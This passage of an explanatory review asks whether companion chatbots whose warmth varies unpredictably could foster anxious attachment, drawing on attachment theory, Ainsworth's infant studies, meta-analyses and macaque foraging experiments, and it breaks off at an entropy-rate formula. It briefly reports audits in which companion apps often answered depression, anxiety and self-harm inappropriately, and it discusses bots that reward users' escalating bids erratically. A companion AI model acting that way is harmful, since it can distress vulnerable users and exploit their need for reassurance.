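# Could Inconsistent Emotional Responsiveness in Companion Bots Foster Anxious Attachment?

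## Companion bots, anxious attachment and what counts as inconsistency

A companion bot is a conversational AI system that someone uses for a continuing emotional relationship, whether or not its makers intended that use. Replika and Character.AI are well-known companion apps, and some people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, in the same way. According to attachment theory, the main psychological account of how people bond with those who comfort and protect them, unreliable care makes people anxious about a relationship. Some researchers suspect that a bot whose warmth is unreliable could have the same effect on its users.

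Suppose a man writes to his companion bot on Monday night that his father is back in hospital and he can't sleep. The bot replies tenderly, mentioning how much the last hospital stay frightened him and asking whether he would rather talk about it or think about something else. On Tuesday he types nearly the same words and gets two sentences saying that hospital stays can be stressful and a regular bedtime may help. The company may have released a new model overnight, a safety filter may have reacted to a word, or the earlier conversations may have dropped out of the system's memory. He can't tell which, so he can't predict how the bot will reply on Wednesday.

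Users notice such inconsistency. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a classifier labelled as likely to come from teenagers. One user wanted the familiar character back, including its wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Another described having a panic attack on waking to find the site down. The researchers looked specifically for posts about attachment and overuse, so the collection doesn't show how common such reactions are.

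### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use companion bots depend heavily on the survey's wording. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) uses a broader definition and reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet had used a chatbot for a social or emotional purpose in the past six months. Those purposes included entertainment, which was by far the most common at 66%. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat.

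In the Elon group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Since the group made up 27% of online adults, those who would miss it a lot are between 6 and 7% of online adults. That is close to Verasight's share of frequent users, and it is probably a better estimate of how many people have something to lose than either headline figure. Most of the group used general assistants; 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

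Companion use is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Those users also reported more loneliness, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led to companion use or resulted from it. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) cites Common Sense Media data in which nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds had used an AI companion or another chatbot, but the figure does not separate the two.

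### How attachment works

John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, began with infants, who cannot protect themselves and so need to keep a protector near. He proposed that an infant continually monitors whether a particular caregiver is available (Duschinsky and Reijman, 2016, *Filming disorganized attachment*). While the caregiver is there and nothing is alarming, the infant plays or sleeps. If alarmed or without contact for too long, the infant stops and cries or crawls until the caregiver is close again. Bowlby called this the attachment behavioural system. The caregiver is called the attachment figure, a term later researchers widened to cover anyone or anything a person seeks out for comfort and safety, especially under stress.

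Psychologists recognise an attachment by four markers, and De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, goes through them for companion bots:

- **Seeking closeness.** In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described daily conversations, and some kept the app open while they worked.
- **Separation distress**, which is sadness or anxiety when the figure is absent or lost. Users have mourned their companions after company updates.
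- **Safe haven**, a source of comfort in bad moments. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.
- **Secure base**, the felt safety that lets a person go off and explore. De Freitas concedes that the evidence is thinnest here.

Researchers still dispute whether these bonds are attachments in Bowlby's sense. The bonds also seem to differ a lot by product. In work that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they had.

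Attachments differ in quality too. In the 1960s the psychologist Mary Ainsworth designed the Strange Situation, a twenty-minute laboratory procedure in which a caregiver twice leaves an infant in an unfamiliar room and comes back. Infants with a secure attachment are upset when the caregiver leaves, go to the caregiver when they return, and settle. Avoidant infants turn away at reunion and appear calm, although their heart rates and stress hormones indicate distress. Infants with resistant (also called ambivalent) attachment show distress even before the caregiver leaves, then cling angrily and are hard to soothe. Cassidy, Stern and colleagues (2024), in *Mary Main’s concept of conditional strategies*, estimate that about 15% of infants are avoidant and 10% resistant, with most of the rest secure.

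*Disorganized attachment in infancy* (Granqvist, Sroufe and colleagues, 2017), a consensus statement by some forty researchers, links each attachment pattern to a typical history of care. Secure infants have had responsive care, avoidant infants have been consistently rejected, and resistant infants have had a caregiver who responded unreliably when they wanted comfort. So poor care alone does not predict clinging, because infants who expect rejection tend to stop seeking comfort.

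Adults show the same two kinds of insecurity, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. People high in avoidance dislike depending on others and keep their distance. People high in anxiety, also called anxious attachment, worry persistently about whether a partner will be available and press for closeness and reassurance.

### The hypothesis, step by step

De Freitas applies this to bots, arguing that updates disturb attachments users have already formed and make the bot's support feel unreliable, which could make those users anxiously attached. Researchers who audited companion apps also saw them respond inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm, and De Freitas suggests that bad replies in a crisis could also undermine users' sense that the bot is safe and reliable. De Freitas reports no test of either claim, but both are inferences from research on people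 and reasonable starting points.

The same paper describes companion bots as always available and reliably validating, more so than human partners. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, but both can be true, because a bot can be available at any hour and still vary in the tone of its replies. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls such bots "precarious attachment figures" because their continuity depends on technical stability and company decisions.

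Research on children and couples suggests a sequence of steps by which uncertain support could lead to anxiety, and each step has a plausible counterpart in conversations with a companion bot.

1. Support becomes uncertain. The user can no longer predict whether a distressed message will bring comfort.
2. The user monitors more closely. In one Strange Situation study that Cassidy and colleagues review, resistant infants looked to their mothers straight after looking at the stranger more than other infants did, and looked more still when the stranger began to engage the mother. A bot user might reread replies for signs of coldness.
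3. Bids for reassurance get stronger. Infants cry and cling; anxious adults play up their fears and complain of inattention. The man with the sick father might describe his night in more desperate terms, or ask the bot whether it still cares about him.
4. Some of the bids work. Adults who stress their weakness and neediness have sometimes won back a neglectful partner's attention.
5. The behaviour persists. *A Lifespan Development Theory of Insecure Attachment and Internalizing Symptoms* describes a "hopeful" stance in resistant children, who may come to believe that help will arrive if the signal is strong enough.

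Psychologists of learning would call the last two steps intermittent reinforcement, which means rewarding a behaviour only some of the time, with no pattern the learner can predict. The sequence is also self-perpetuating, because someone who watches for coldness will find more of it. Cassidy and colleagues describe the result in adults as an attachment system that is always active, alert for threats and separations.

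The fourth step is the most likely to go differently with a bot. If a safety filter answers every desperate message with the same stock text, stronger bids always fail, and the theory would predict that the user gives up on the bot. If the model instead responds with a lot of sympathy whenever the user escalates, the user learns to escalate but has little reason to doubt that it will work. Only a bot that rewards escalation some of the time would reproduce what the resistant infant faces.

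### Three things "inconsistent" can mean

People call a companion bot inconsistent when it is colder than they would like, when its warmth varies for no reason they can see, and when its tone changes with the occasion. These three cases are very different in attachment theory. As an invented example, suppose a rater scores the warmth (friendliness and affection) of each reply from 0 to 10, and three bots each answer four sad messages and four practical ones.

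| Bot | Replies to sad messages | Replies to practical messages | Average | Total variance | Variance within each kind of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily cool | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 9, 4, 4, 9 | 4, 9, 9, 4 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Fitting | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0 |

The erratic bot and the fitting bot have the same average and the same overall spread. Anyone who measured only those would call them equally inconsistent. What separates them is whether the user's own message predicts the reply, and a standard identity splits the variance along exactly that line. With $W$ for the warmth of a reply and $S$ for the user's signal,

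$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(W \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[W \mid S]).$$

The first term on the right is the variation in the bot's responses to the same kind of message. The second is the variation that comes from adjusting to the user. The erratic bot's variance is all in the first term, and the fitting bot's is all in the second.

Psychologists call a reply contingent when it depends on the other person's signal, and contingency is central to the infant findings. Duschinsky and Reijman report that home observers found the caregivers of resistant infants "not contingent" in their responses. The worry about anxious attachment therefore applies to a bot whose replies vary erratically. A bot that is always cool resembles the rebuffing caregiver, who is associated with avoidance. A bot that varies its tone to fit the user's signals is doing what good caregivers do, and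 a designer who flattened its tone for consistency would make it worse.

De Freitas's two examples don't fit neatly into any of these rows. If an update makes a warm companion cool in March and it stays cool, the variance over the whole year is large, but by May the user knows quite well what to expect. In terms of attachment theory, that user has a loss to grieve and then a steadily cool companion. Anxiety seems more likely after repeated updates and reversals, or if the first update leaves the user constantly expecting another. Bad crisis replies are also hard to classify, because an app that answers every mention of self-harm with the same unsuitable text is predictable. The audits found that apps "often" respond inappropriately, but that doesn't show whether the same message would get a good reply one day and a bad one the next.

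### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose an erratic bot does unsettle its users. What exactly would have changed?

The most modest possibility is bot-specific anxiety, in which a user worries whether one particular bot will be there and be kind, and keeps seeking reassurance from it. Duschinsky and Reijman note that in infant research, a child's attachment pattern with one parent has no association with the pattern with the other, so someone could plausibly be anxious about a bot and secure with a spouse.

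The claim that a bot can change a user's general attachment style is much bigger, and should need strong evidence. *Attachment theory and affect regulation* (2003) defines attachment style as a systematic pattern of expectations, emotions and behaviour that comes from internalising a particular history of attachment experiences. Most adults have a long history of such experiences with many people, and a few weeks of uneven replies would have to compete with all of it to cause a lasting shift. Expectations formed with one bot may well carry over to another, though, which would be an intermediate effect. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users chat with a generic bot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, users' perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companion, although this comparison did not measure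 anxiety.

Craving is weak evidence of anxious attachment. Hwang and colleagues list attachment separately from three signs of dependence on an activity: salience (it dominates thinking and behaviour), tolerance (it takes more and more to get the same effect) and withdrawal (unpleasant feelings when it stops). Intermittent reinforcement could plausibly produce these signs without any worry about a relationship. Heavy use is even weaker evidence, because people also spend hours with things that make them content.

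Withdrawal and separation distress can look identical from outside, and the Reddit user who panicked when the site went down might have been showing either. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether another chatbot would do. Someone who misses the activity should be fairly happy with a substitute, whereas the user who wanted the old wording and emojis back was missing a particular companion.

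Research on this question covers infants, monkeys, couples, company updates and randomised chatbot trials, but very little of it both examines erratic warmth and measures anxiety about the source of that warmth. Judging each case requires knowing which kind of inconsistency was present and which of the three outcomes the researchers measured.

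## Ainsworth's Baltimore families and the later tests of inconsistent care

Most accounts of why unreliable care makes children anxious trace back to one study, which Mary Ainsworth ran in Baltimore in the 1960s. Reference works tend to describe its result in terms of consistency. The encyclopedia entry *Ainsworth, Mary D. Salter*, for example, states that a secure bond grows when the caregiver "answers consistently and appropriately". Consistency and appropriateness are separate qualities, since a mother can answer well on most days and badly on others, or be reliably cold. The Baltimore data provide much better evidence about appropriateness than about consistency.

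### Seventy hours in each home

Ainsworth's team found white, middle-class families through paediatricians in private practice and visited them from the baby's birth, for about four hours every three weeks. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn (1997), in *Sensitivity and Attachment*, report that the team studied 26 mothers and babies, with more than 70 hours of observation in each home. Some later researchers relied on a single visit.

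Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton (1969), in *Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds*, reported on 23 of the pairs. For every visit in the last three months of the baby's first year, judges scored the mother on four nine-point scales. The main scale, sensitivity, measured how well she noticed and read the baby's signals and how promptly and appropriately she responded. The others covered whether she accepted or rejected the baby, cooperated with or interrupted what he was doing, and was accessible or ignored him. Three of the five judges worked without seeing any other assessment of the family. Pairs of judges agreed closely, with correlations between .86 and .89.

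### The Strange Situation, episode by episode

When the baby was 51 weeks old, the mother brought him to a university room with a nine-foot square of clear floor. A small chair with toys stood at one end, and chairs for the mother and a stranger at the other. Eight episodes followed in a fixed order, each a little more stressful than the one before.

| Episode | With the baby | Length | What happens |
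|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mother, experimenter | 30 seconds | The experimenter shows them in |
| 2 | Mother | 3 minutes | The mother sits; the baby is free to explore |
| 3 | Mother, stranger | 3 minutes | A woman comes in, sits quietly, chats with the mother, then offers the baby a toy |
| 4 | Stranger | 3 minutes or less | The mother slips out |
| 5 | Mother | Variable | First reunion; the mother pauses at the door to see what the baby does |
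| 6 | Nobody | 3 minutes or less | The mother says goodbye and leaves |
| 7 | Stranger | 3 minutes or less | The stranger returns and offers comfort if the baby needs it |
| 8 | Mother | Variable | Second reunion |

Two observers behind a one-way window dictated a running account while a timer clicked every 15 seconds. The team cut an episode short if the baby became very upset.

Ainsworth first sorted babies mainly by how much they cried when their mothers left. She changed the system because how they behaved when their mothers returned seemed to match what her team had seen at home better than the crying did. In the new system, observers scored how much each baby sought closeness to his mother, held on to contact with her, avoided her and resisted her.

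Resistant babies score high on both seeking contact with their mother and resisting it. Ainsworth, Blehar and colleagues (1978) divide them into two subgroups in *Criteria for Classification*. Babies in one are openly angry and may hit or kick her or throw down the toys she offers. Babies in the other are strikingly passive. They cry for her instead of going to her, and protest when she puts them down.

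### Four mothers of resistant infants

Of the 23 babies, 13 were secure, 6 avoidant and 4 resistant. Silvia Bell, a co-author, put another 33 babies through the procedure and found 4 more resistant ones, but nobody had observed those families at home. So all the study's findings about how the mothers of resistant infants behaved come from four women.

The judges found all four mothers insensitive, and sensitivity scores did not separate them from the mothers of avoidant infants. Two of them, the mothers of the passive babies, delighted in being mothers but found a baby's demands hard to bear. They left their babies alone in cribs to cry for long stretches, and when they did step in, their response was unrelated to the babies' signals. The other two had little in common. One interrupted her daughter constantly to train her, show her off or cuddle her. The other was preoccupied and reacted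 only to what she took for an emergency.

Ainsworth's team used the phrase "inconsistently sensitive" for the mothers of four *secure* babies. These mothers gave their babies a lot of attention at some times and little at others. Two of them would interrupt the baby for a cuddle he didn't want, then brush him off when he came for one. At home the babies adjusted, sometimes using their mother as a base for exploring and sometimes ignoring her, and they could become very insistent after a rebuff. That insistence fits the companion-bot hypothesis, which assumes escalating bids for reassurance. In the Strange Situation, though, these babies showed little or no distress, kept playing, and greeted their mothers when they came back. Ainsworth and her co-authors thought the steady play was partly a defence, but they still counted the babies as secure.

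In the founding study, the mothers whom the researchers called inconsistent had secure infants. Four families are too few to refute or establish a hypothesis, but this result fits poorly with the textbook account.

One possible explanation is that infants judge how likely a caregiver is to respond. Cassidy, Jones and Shaver (2013), in *Contributions of attachment theory and research*, discuss Bowlby's use of the phrase "good enough" mothering, which means care that answers the baby's signals often enough for him to count on it. A baby who usually gets comfort when he asks for it could tolerate quite a few lapses. They also point out that this idea assumes infants form expectations of how a person will treat them from past dealings with that person, which no experiment had shown as of 2013.

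The mothers of the resistant infants were also unpredictable. Ainsworth and her co-authors called the interventions of the two ignoring mothers "absolutely non-contingent" on the baby's signals, the same quality that made the bot in the earlier example erratic. All four mothers were playful and affectionate on occasion, and they didn't usually rebuff the baby outright. A baby who cries alone for an hour, and is later picked up and played with for his mother's own reasons, gets little comfort on average and cannot tell when it will come. Because these mothers were both low in sensitivity and erratic, the study cannot show which of the two mattered.

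The theory has the same ambiguity. *Patterns of Attachment* (1978), Ainsworth and her colleagues' report on the whole project, follows Bowlby in separating alarm from anxiety. Bowlby compared the child to an army in the field, which may fear the enemy in front of it (alarm) or fear losing the line back to its base (anxiety). On this account, a baby becomes anxiously attached when experience gives him no reason to expect that his mother will be accessible and responsive. Irregular care and care that is nearly always missing both meet that condition.

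Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant—Mother Attachment*, wrote that a baby whose mother disregarded its signals, or answered them late or in a grossly inappropriate way, was anxious, "not knowing what to expect of her". She meant avoidant babies as well as resistant ones. She inferred the baby's uncertainty from the mother's low sensitivity and had no separate measure of it.

### What the midpoint of the scale measures

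The wording of Ainsworth's *Maternal Sensitivity Scales* (1969) suggests that the sensitivity scores themselves can't show whether inconsistency matters. She described five of the nine points. A mother who scores 9 reads even subtle signals and nearly always responds well, while one who scores 7 misses some of the subtle ones. Point 5, the midpoint, is labeled "Inconsistently sensitive". A mother at this point can be quite sensitive but has periods when she isn't, though "she is more frequently sensitive than insensitive". At 3, she frequently fails to respond properly but can do so when the baby is truly distressed. At 1, she follows her own wishes and moods almost entirely, and any match with the baby's signals is often coincidence.

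This is roughly a scale of how often a mother responds sensitively, so her average and her variability are linked. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of her responses is either sensitive (1) or not (0), and that a share $p$ are sensitive. Her average is then $p$ and her variance is $p(1-p)$. The shares below are invented, but any plausible ones would give the same shape.

| Point | Ainsworth's label | Share of moments handled sensitively | Variance |
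|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Highly sensitive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Sensitive | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Inconsistently sensitive | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Insensitive | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Highly insensitive | 0.10 | 0.09 |

From 9 down to 5 on Ainsworth's sensitivity scale, care becomes both worse and less steady, so a study that compares sensitive mothers with middling ones can't separate the effects of poor care from those of inconsistent care. Only the bottom half of the scale can. Resistant infants should be most common around 5 and 3 and rarer at 1 if variability makes infants resistant, but most common at 1 if poor care does. The Baltimore mothers of resistant infants scored towards the low end, but there were only four of them.

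Even that test would be crude, because the variance in the table ignores both the pattern of a mother's responses and whether her baby's signals prompt them. A mother who is attentive every morning and distracted every evening has the same $p$ as one who switches at random, but her baby might learn when to expect attention. Ainsworth also put mothers at the bottom of the scale if their responses matched the baby's signals only by coincidence. Such a mother seldom responds well, so her variance is low, but when she does respond well, the baby has done little to bring it about.

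The Baltimore team lost more information when it combined the visits. The judges scored each visit separately, but the mother's final rating was nearly always the median. A mother who scored 5 on all five visits would have the same median as one who scored 9, 1, 5, 9 and 1. The spread of the visit scores would have been a decent first measure of inconsistency, if anyone had analysed it.

### Later studies of resistant infants

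Researchers who followed Ainsworth had few resistant infants to study because the pattern is rare. To compare the three patterns directly, one group in the late 1980s picked ten infants of each kind from a sample of 51. Ten resistant infants is more than Ainsworth's four, but still very few.

In *Origins of attachment*, Isabella (1993) observed mothers and babies at home when the babies were 1, 4 and 9 months old, then assessed attachment at one year. Mothers whose babies turned out secure had been more responsive than the other mothers at 1 and 4 months, and less rejecting at 1 and 9 months. The mothers of future resistant infants were the least responsive and most rejecting group at 1 month. Relative to the other mothers, they became less rejecting over the following months, while the mothers of future avoidant infants became more rejecting. This may explain why Ainsworth, whose ratings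 came from the end of the first year, found the mothers of resistant infants less rejecting than the mothers of avoidant ones.

A baby in that position has seen rejection give way to something better, which might teach him to persist. Isabella's result is a trend over eight months, unlike care that varies with no pattern. It is more like a companion bot that changes in one update and stays changed than one that is tender one day and curt the next.

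Among these studies, *Interactional synchrony and the origins of infant-mother attachment* (Isabella and Belsky, 1991) provides the best support for the role of inconsistency. It examined whether exchanges between mother and baby were reciprocal and well timed, or one-sided, unresponsive or intrusive. Pairs who later became secure had more of the well-timed exchanges. As the researchers had predicted, mothers of avoidant infants were intrusive and overstimulating, whereas mothers of resistant infants were underinvolved and inconsistent. Because this finding combines underinvolvement with inconsistency, it again leaves open whether the resistant infants were reacting to how little involvement they got or to how irregularly they got it.

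Jude Cassidy and Lisa Berlin ran into the same difficulty in their 1994 review of research on the resistant pattern. They found evidence that mothers of resistant infants were less available than mothers of secure infants, and they interpreted the clinging as a strategy for holding the attention of a parent whose availability is low or uncertain. That interpretation is sensible, but low and uncertain availability would call for different remedies, and the studies they reviewed rarely measured them separately.

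### The meta-analyses

De Wolff and van IJzendoorn's meta-analysis pooled 66 studies with 4,176 mother-infant pairs. In the 21 studies that used methods close to Ainsworth's, with 1,099 pairs, the correlation between a mother's sensitivity and her infant's security was .20, or .24 after a correction for measurement error, compared with .78 in the Baltimore study.

Chance in sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since with 23 pairs an ordinary 95% confidence interval around .78 runs from about .54 to .90. The gap surely arose partly because Ainsworth's team developed both its measures on these same families. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn called the study exploratory, left it out of the studies they pooled, and suggested that such a high correlation may mean the two measures were capturing much the same thing.

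Defenders of the original figure also argued that later researchers found weaker links because they hadn't watched for long enough. A 1997 meta-analysis found that studies with longer observations did not report stronger links. With far more data, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal and paternal sensitivity*, found that they do. Longer observation therefore seems to reveal a stronger link, though nothing in either meta-analysis suggests it would bring the figure back to .78.

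The overall correlation between caregiver sensitivity and child security in the 2024 analysis was .25, based on 174 samples and 22,914 pairs of children and caregivers. It was .26 for mothers and .21 for fathers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, and $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, or about 6%. Predicting each child's security from the caregiver's sensitivity would therefore reduce squared error by about 6% compared with guessing the average for every child. The remaining 94% of the variance includes everything else in the child's life and measurement error.

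De Wolff and van IJzendoorn argue that a small share of variance can still matter in practice, and they illustrate this by converting their correlation of .24 into a difference in rates. If half of mothers were sensitive and half of infants secure, 62% of the sensitive mothers' infants would be secure, compared with 38% of the others'. These percentages only restate the correlation, since they are 50 plus and minus half of 24, but they make clear that "6% of the variance" is no reason to dismiss the link.

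De Wolff and van IJzendoorn separately analysed the studies that recorded only how quickly or how often a mother responded, not how well. In those studies, the correlation with attachment security was .10, significantly lower than for sensitivity. A bot that replies within seconds at any hour would score very high on speed and frequency. Cassidy, Jones and Shaver cite several studies in which a mother's response to *distress* predicted attachment better than her behaviour at other times. If that carries over to bots, their replies to frightened or miserable messages should matter more than their general chattiness.

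The 1997 analysis gives no result for resistant infants alone, because only some of its studies had reported the insecure types separately and the authors pooled them. Madigan and colleagues analyzed the avoidant and resistant patterns separately, using 43 samples for each. A mother's sensitivity correlated at −.24 with avoidant attachment and at only −.12 with resistant attachment, so it accounted for under 1.5% of the variance in resistant attachment.

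The rarity of resistant infants accounts for a little of that difference. If about 15% of infants are avoidant and 10% resistant, the same gap in care that produces a correlation of −.24 for avoidance would produce roughly −.20 for resistance. The rest has two possible explanations. Variable care may produce resistance, but most often in the middle of the scale, and a correlation misses much of such an effect because it fits a straight line. Or resistant attachment may depend less on care than avoidant attachment does, and more on the child. I know of no way to choose between these from the published averages, but a reanalysis that plotted the share of resistant infants at each point of the scale would help.

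### Van den Boom's trial

None of these correlations shows the direction of cause, since an easy baby may make his mother look sensitive. The Dutch psychologist Dymphna van den Boom tested the direction in an experiment published in 1994. She selected 100 unusually irritable newborns from low-income families and randomly assigned their mothers to training or a control group. When the babies were between six and nine months old, a trainer visited each mother in the training group three times and coached her to notice, interpret and respond to her baby's signals.

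The trained mothers became more responsive, and at twelve months well over twice as many of their infants were secure as in the control group. Random assignment should have made the babies' temperaments similar in both groups, so the training is the most plausible cause. Other programmes have had more modest results. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn cite a meta-analysis of attachment interventions with a combined effect of 0.48 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual conventions.

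Van den Boom's result is the strongest evidence here that responsive care makes infants more secure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency. A mother who learns to answer more of her baby's signals becomes more responsive on average and also has fewer unexplained lapses. To separate these effects, a trial would need a group of mothers who became more consistent without becoming more responsive overall, and no sensible parenting programme would aim for that.

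### The temperament objection

The developmental psychologist Jerome Kagan argued that the three groups in the Strange Situation might instead reflect inborn differences in how infants react to stress. Some babies are easily upset, so they scream when their mothers leave and are hard to settle afterwards, while others barely notice the separation. On this view, the procedure measures the baby's temperament, and the history of care has little effect on the result.

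Sroufe (1985), in *Attachment and Temperament*, replied with findings that are hard to explain if attachment depends only on the infant. Infants can show different patterns with different caregivers. The pattern also changes when the caregiver's circumstances change, and researchers can predict it from the caregiver's own childhood. Belsky reviewed the evidence on both sides and judged mothering the more powerful influence on security. Cassidy, Jones and Shaver add that neither twin studies nor studies of particular genes had found a genetic component in whether an infant is secure or insecure.

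This reply works well for whether an infant is secure, but less well for which kind of insecurity an infant develops, which is the question the hypothesis about inconsistent care depends on. Cassidy, Jones and Shaver mention a study in which a variant of a serotonin gene predicted the subtype but not security. Ainsworth herself accepted in 1979, based on two studies of newborns, that resistant babies might be constitutionally "difficult" from birth. She thought such a baby was especially likely to become anxious if the mother's personality or situation made it hard for her to respond.

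Together, these findings suggest an account of resistant attachment in which poor care, whether or not it is inconsistent, makes an infant insecure, and temperament determines whether he protests or withdraws. This account is no better proven than the usual one, but it would explain why sensitivity predicts resistance so weakly. Research on companion bots faces a similar problem with adults, because people who already worry about being abandoned may be quicker to notice a cold reply and more upset by it.

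### What this supports

Research on infants provides good evidence that responsive care makes children more secure, including one strong trial and a modest, well-replicated correlation. The evidence that unpredictable care makes children anxious, beyond the effect of the care's average quality, is much weaker than textbooks suggest. It comes from a handful of small studies in which the erratic mothers were also the unresponsive ones. A proper test would measure unpredictability separately from sensitivity, for example by tracking how unpredictable a mother's signals are from moment to moment, or would vary the predictability of care in an experiment. Until such tests are done, a designer can cite Ainsworth's tradition as a reason to make a companion bot respond well to distress, but not as proof that inconsistent warmth is itself harmful.

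## Monkey mothers with unpredictable food, and human mothers with unpredictable signals

Researchers can't ethically make human mothers erratic to see how it affects their babies, but they have come close with monkeys by making the mothers' food unpredictable. Leonard Rosenblum's laboratory in Brooklyn began publishing these experiments on bonnet macaques, a sociable monkey from southern India, in the 1980s. His colleagues were still analysing the data more than thirty years later.

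### Easy food, hard food and food that changes

*Maternal hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis response to foraging uncertainty* (Coplan, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard procedure. Four to seven mothers and their infants share a pen with a foraging cart, a container with openings along its sides. In an easy fortnight the food lies exposed in the cart, and in a hard fortnight the mothers have to dig for it under wood chips. Easy and hard fortnights alternate for 16 weeks, starting with an easy one. There is always enough to eat. The mothers in this study kept their weight and the infants gained weight normally, so hunger can't explain the results.

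The researchers call this variable foraging demand. Comparing it only with easy food would leave a problem, because mothers whose food varies also work harder than mothers whose food is always exposed. Some of the experiments therefore included a group whose food was always hard to get. Those mothers spent twice as many weeks digging as the variable group, but they knew what each day would bring. The two explanations predict different results:

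| Mothers' food | Hard weeks out of 16 | If hard work harms infants | If change harms infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always easy | 0 | Least affected | Little affected |
| Variable | 8 | In between | Most affected |
| Always hard | 16 | Most affected | Little affected |

Rosenblum and Gayle Paully published the first comparison of all three groups in 1984. Infants in the variable group clung to their mothers the most and played and explored the least, which fits the last column.

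Later spinal fluid measurements of corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a hormone the brain releases to start a stress response, fit this pattern too. Coplan and colleagues cite an earlier finding from their laboratory that CRF levels were about the same in monkeys whose mothers always had to forage hard and monkeys whose mothers always foraged easily. Monkeys from the variable group had higher levels, and *Persistent elevations of cerebrospinal fluid concentrations of corticotropin-releasing factor* (1996) reports the difference in adults, years after the foraging experiment ended. According to Coplan, Trost and colleagues (1998), the researchers assigned mothers to variable or steady foraging at random, so the mothers' own temperaments are an unlikely explanation.

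None of the studies of human infants in the previous section had a group comparable to the always-hard group, so the macaque work is the best evidence so far that unpredictability does harm that hardship alone does not.

The macaque experiment most like the Strange Situation is less informative. In 1991 Andrews and Rosenblum put mothers and infants in an unfamiliar place. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of stress research across species, reports that infants whose mothers had unpredictable food were less likely to explore than infants whose mothers had easy food. The comparison had no group whose food was always hard to get, so the mothers' extra work could explain the result as well as the unpredictability could.

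### From the mother's food to the infant

The experimenters varied the food, but it is an inference that the mothers' care varied with it. Coplan and colleagues hypothesize that the mother becomes "emotionally unavailable" to her infant. *Early life stress and macaque amygdala hypertrophy* states that the changing conditions "putatively" kept mothers from attending to their infants properly. However, a mother who is unavailable for 16 weeks may give consistently poor care. Comparison with the always-hard group therefore separates the effects of unpredictable food from those of scarce food, but it doesn't separate the effects of unpredictable care from those of poor care, which is the distinction that matters for companion bots.

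The mother's stress seems to be part of how unpredictable food affects her infant. *Synchronized maternal-infant elevations of primate CSF CRF concentrations* (2005) reports that CRF rose together in mothers and infants when 24 pairs went through variable foraging. Rosenblum and Andrews argued in *Influences of environmental demand on maternal behavior and infant development* (1994) that the environment affects a young monkey mainly through its attachment to its mother. On their account, a mother who copes well can prepare her infant for periodic interruptions in her attention.

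How a mother reacted also depended on her rank in the pen. Under variable foraging, dominant mothers were further from their infants and subordinate mothers were closer. Coplan and colleagues report that rank explained more than 80% of the variance in distance, but was unrelated to distance in groups that hadn't been through the procedure. They suspect that mothers were watching the hierarchy instead of responding to their infants. If so, some of the harm came from competition among mothers, which has no obvious counterpart when one person talks to one bot.

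The monkeys' food was also only partly unpredictable. It was easy to get for two weeks and hard to get for the next two, on a regular schedule with seven changes in 16 weeks. A macaque presumably can't count fortnights, so each change may well come as a surprise, but on most days the food is as easy or hard to get as it was the day before. The closest parallel among companion bots is a bot that is repeatedly updated and then changed back.

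The samples are small, and several of the papers reuse the same animals. The 24 pairs in the 2017 analysis lived in four pens. Mothers in a pen shared a cart and a hierarchy, so they weren't independent, and the effective sample is somewhere between 4 and 24. All four pens eventually went through variable foraging. The researchers staggered the start to compare exposed pens with pens still waiting, but the infants in the two groups differed somewhat in age.

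The infant's age when the procedure begins may matter a lot. *Cerebrospinal fluid concentrations of biogenic amines and corticotropin-releasing factor* (2002) compared 11 adolescent monkeys whose mothers had gone through variable foraging with 9 whose mothers had not. This time the procedure had begun later in infancy, and the exposed monkeys had *lower* CRF than the controls. The researchers concluded that timing determines the direction of the effect. That is possible, and *Maternal-infant response to variable foraging demand in nonhuman primates* (2006) later compared 13 pairs who started early with 11 who started late. But chance can also reverse an effect between small samples, so the hormone results deserve less confidence.

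### Measuring a mother's unpredictability

Researchers can't assign human mothers to a schedule, but they can measure how predictable a mother's own behaviour is, which the macaque studies left to inference. The psychologist Elysia Davis and her colleagues film a mother playing with her baby and record, moment by moment, whether she is giving the baby sound, touch or something to look at. Each signal is either present or absent, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations, including none at all. The researchers count a transition whenever the combination changes.

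They then ask how well the current combination predicts the next one. The measure is the entropy rate:

$$H = -\sum_i \pi(i) \sum_j p(j \mid i)\,\log_2 p(j \mid i).$$

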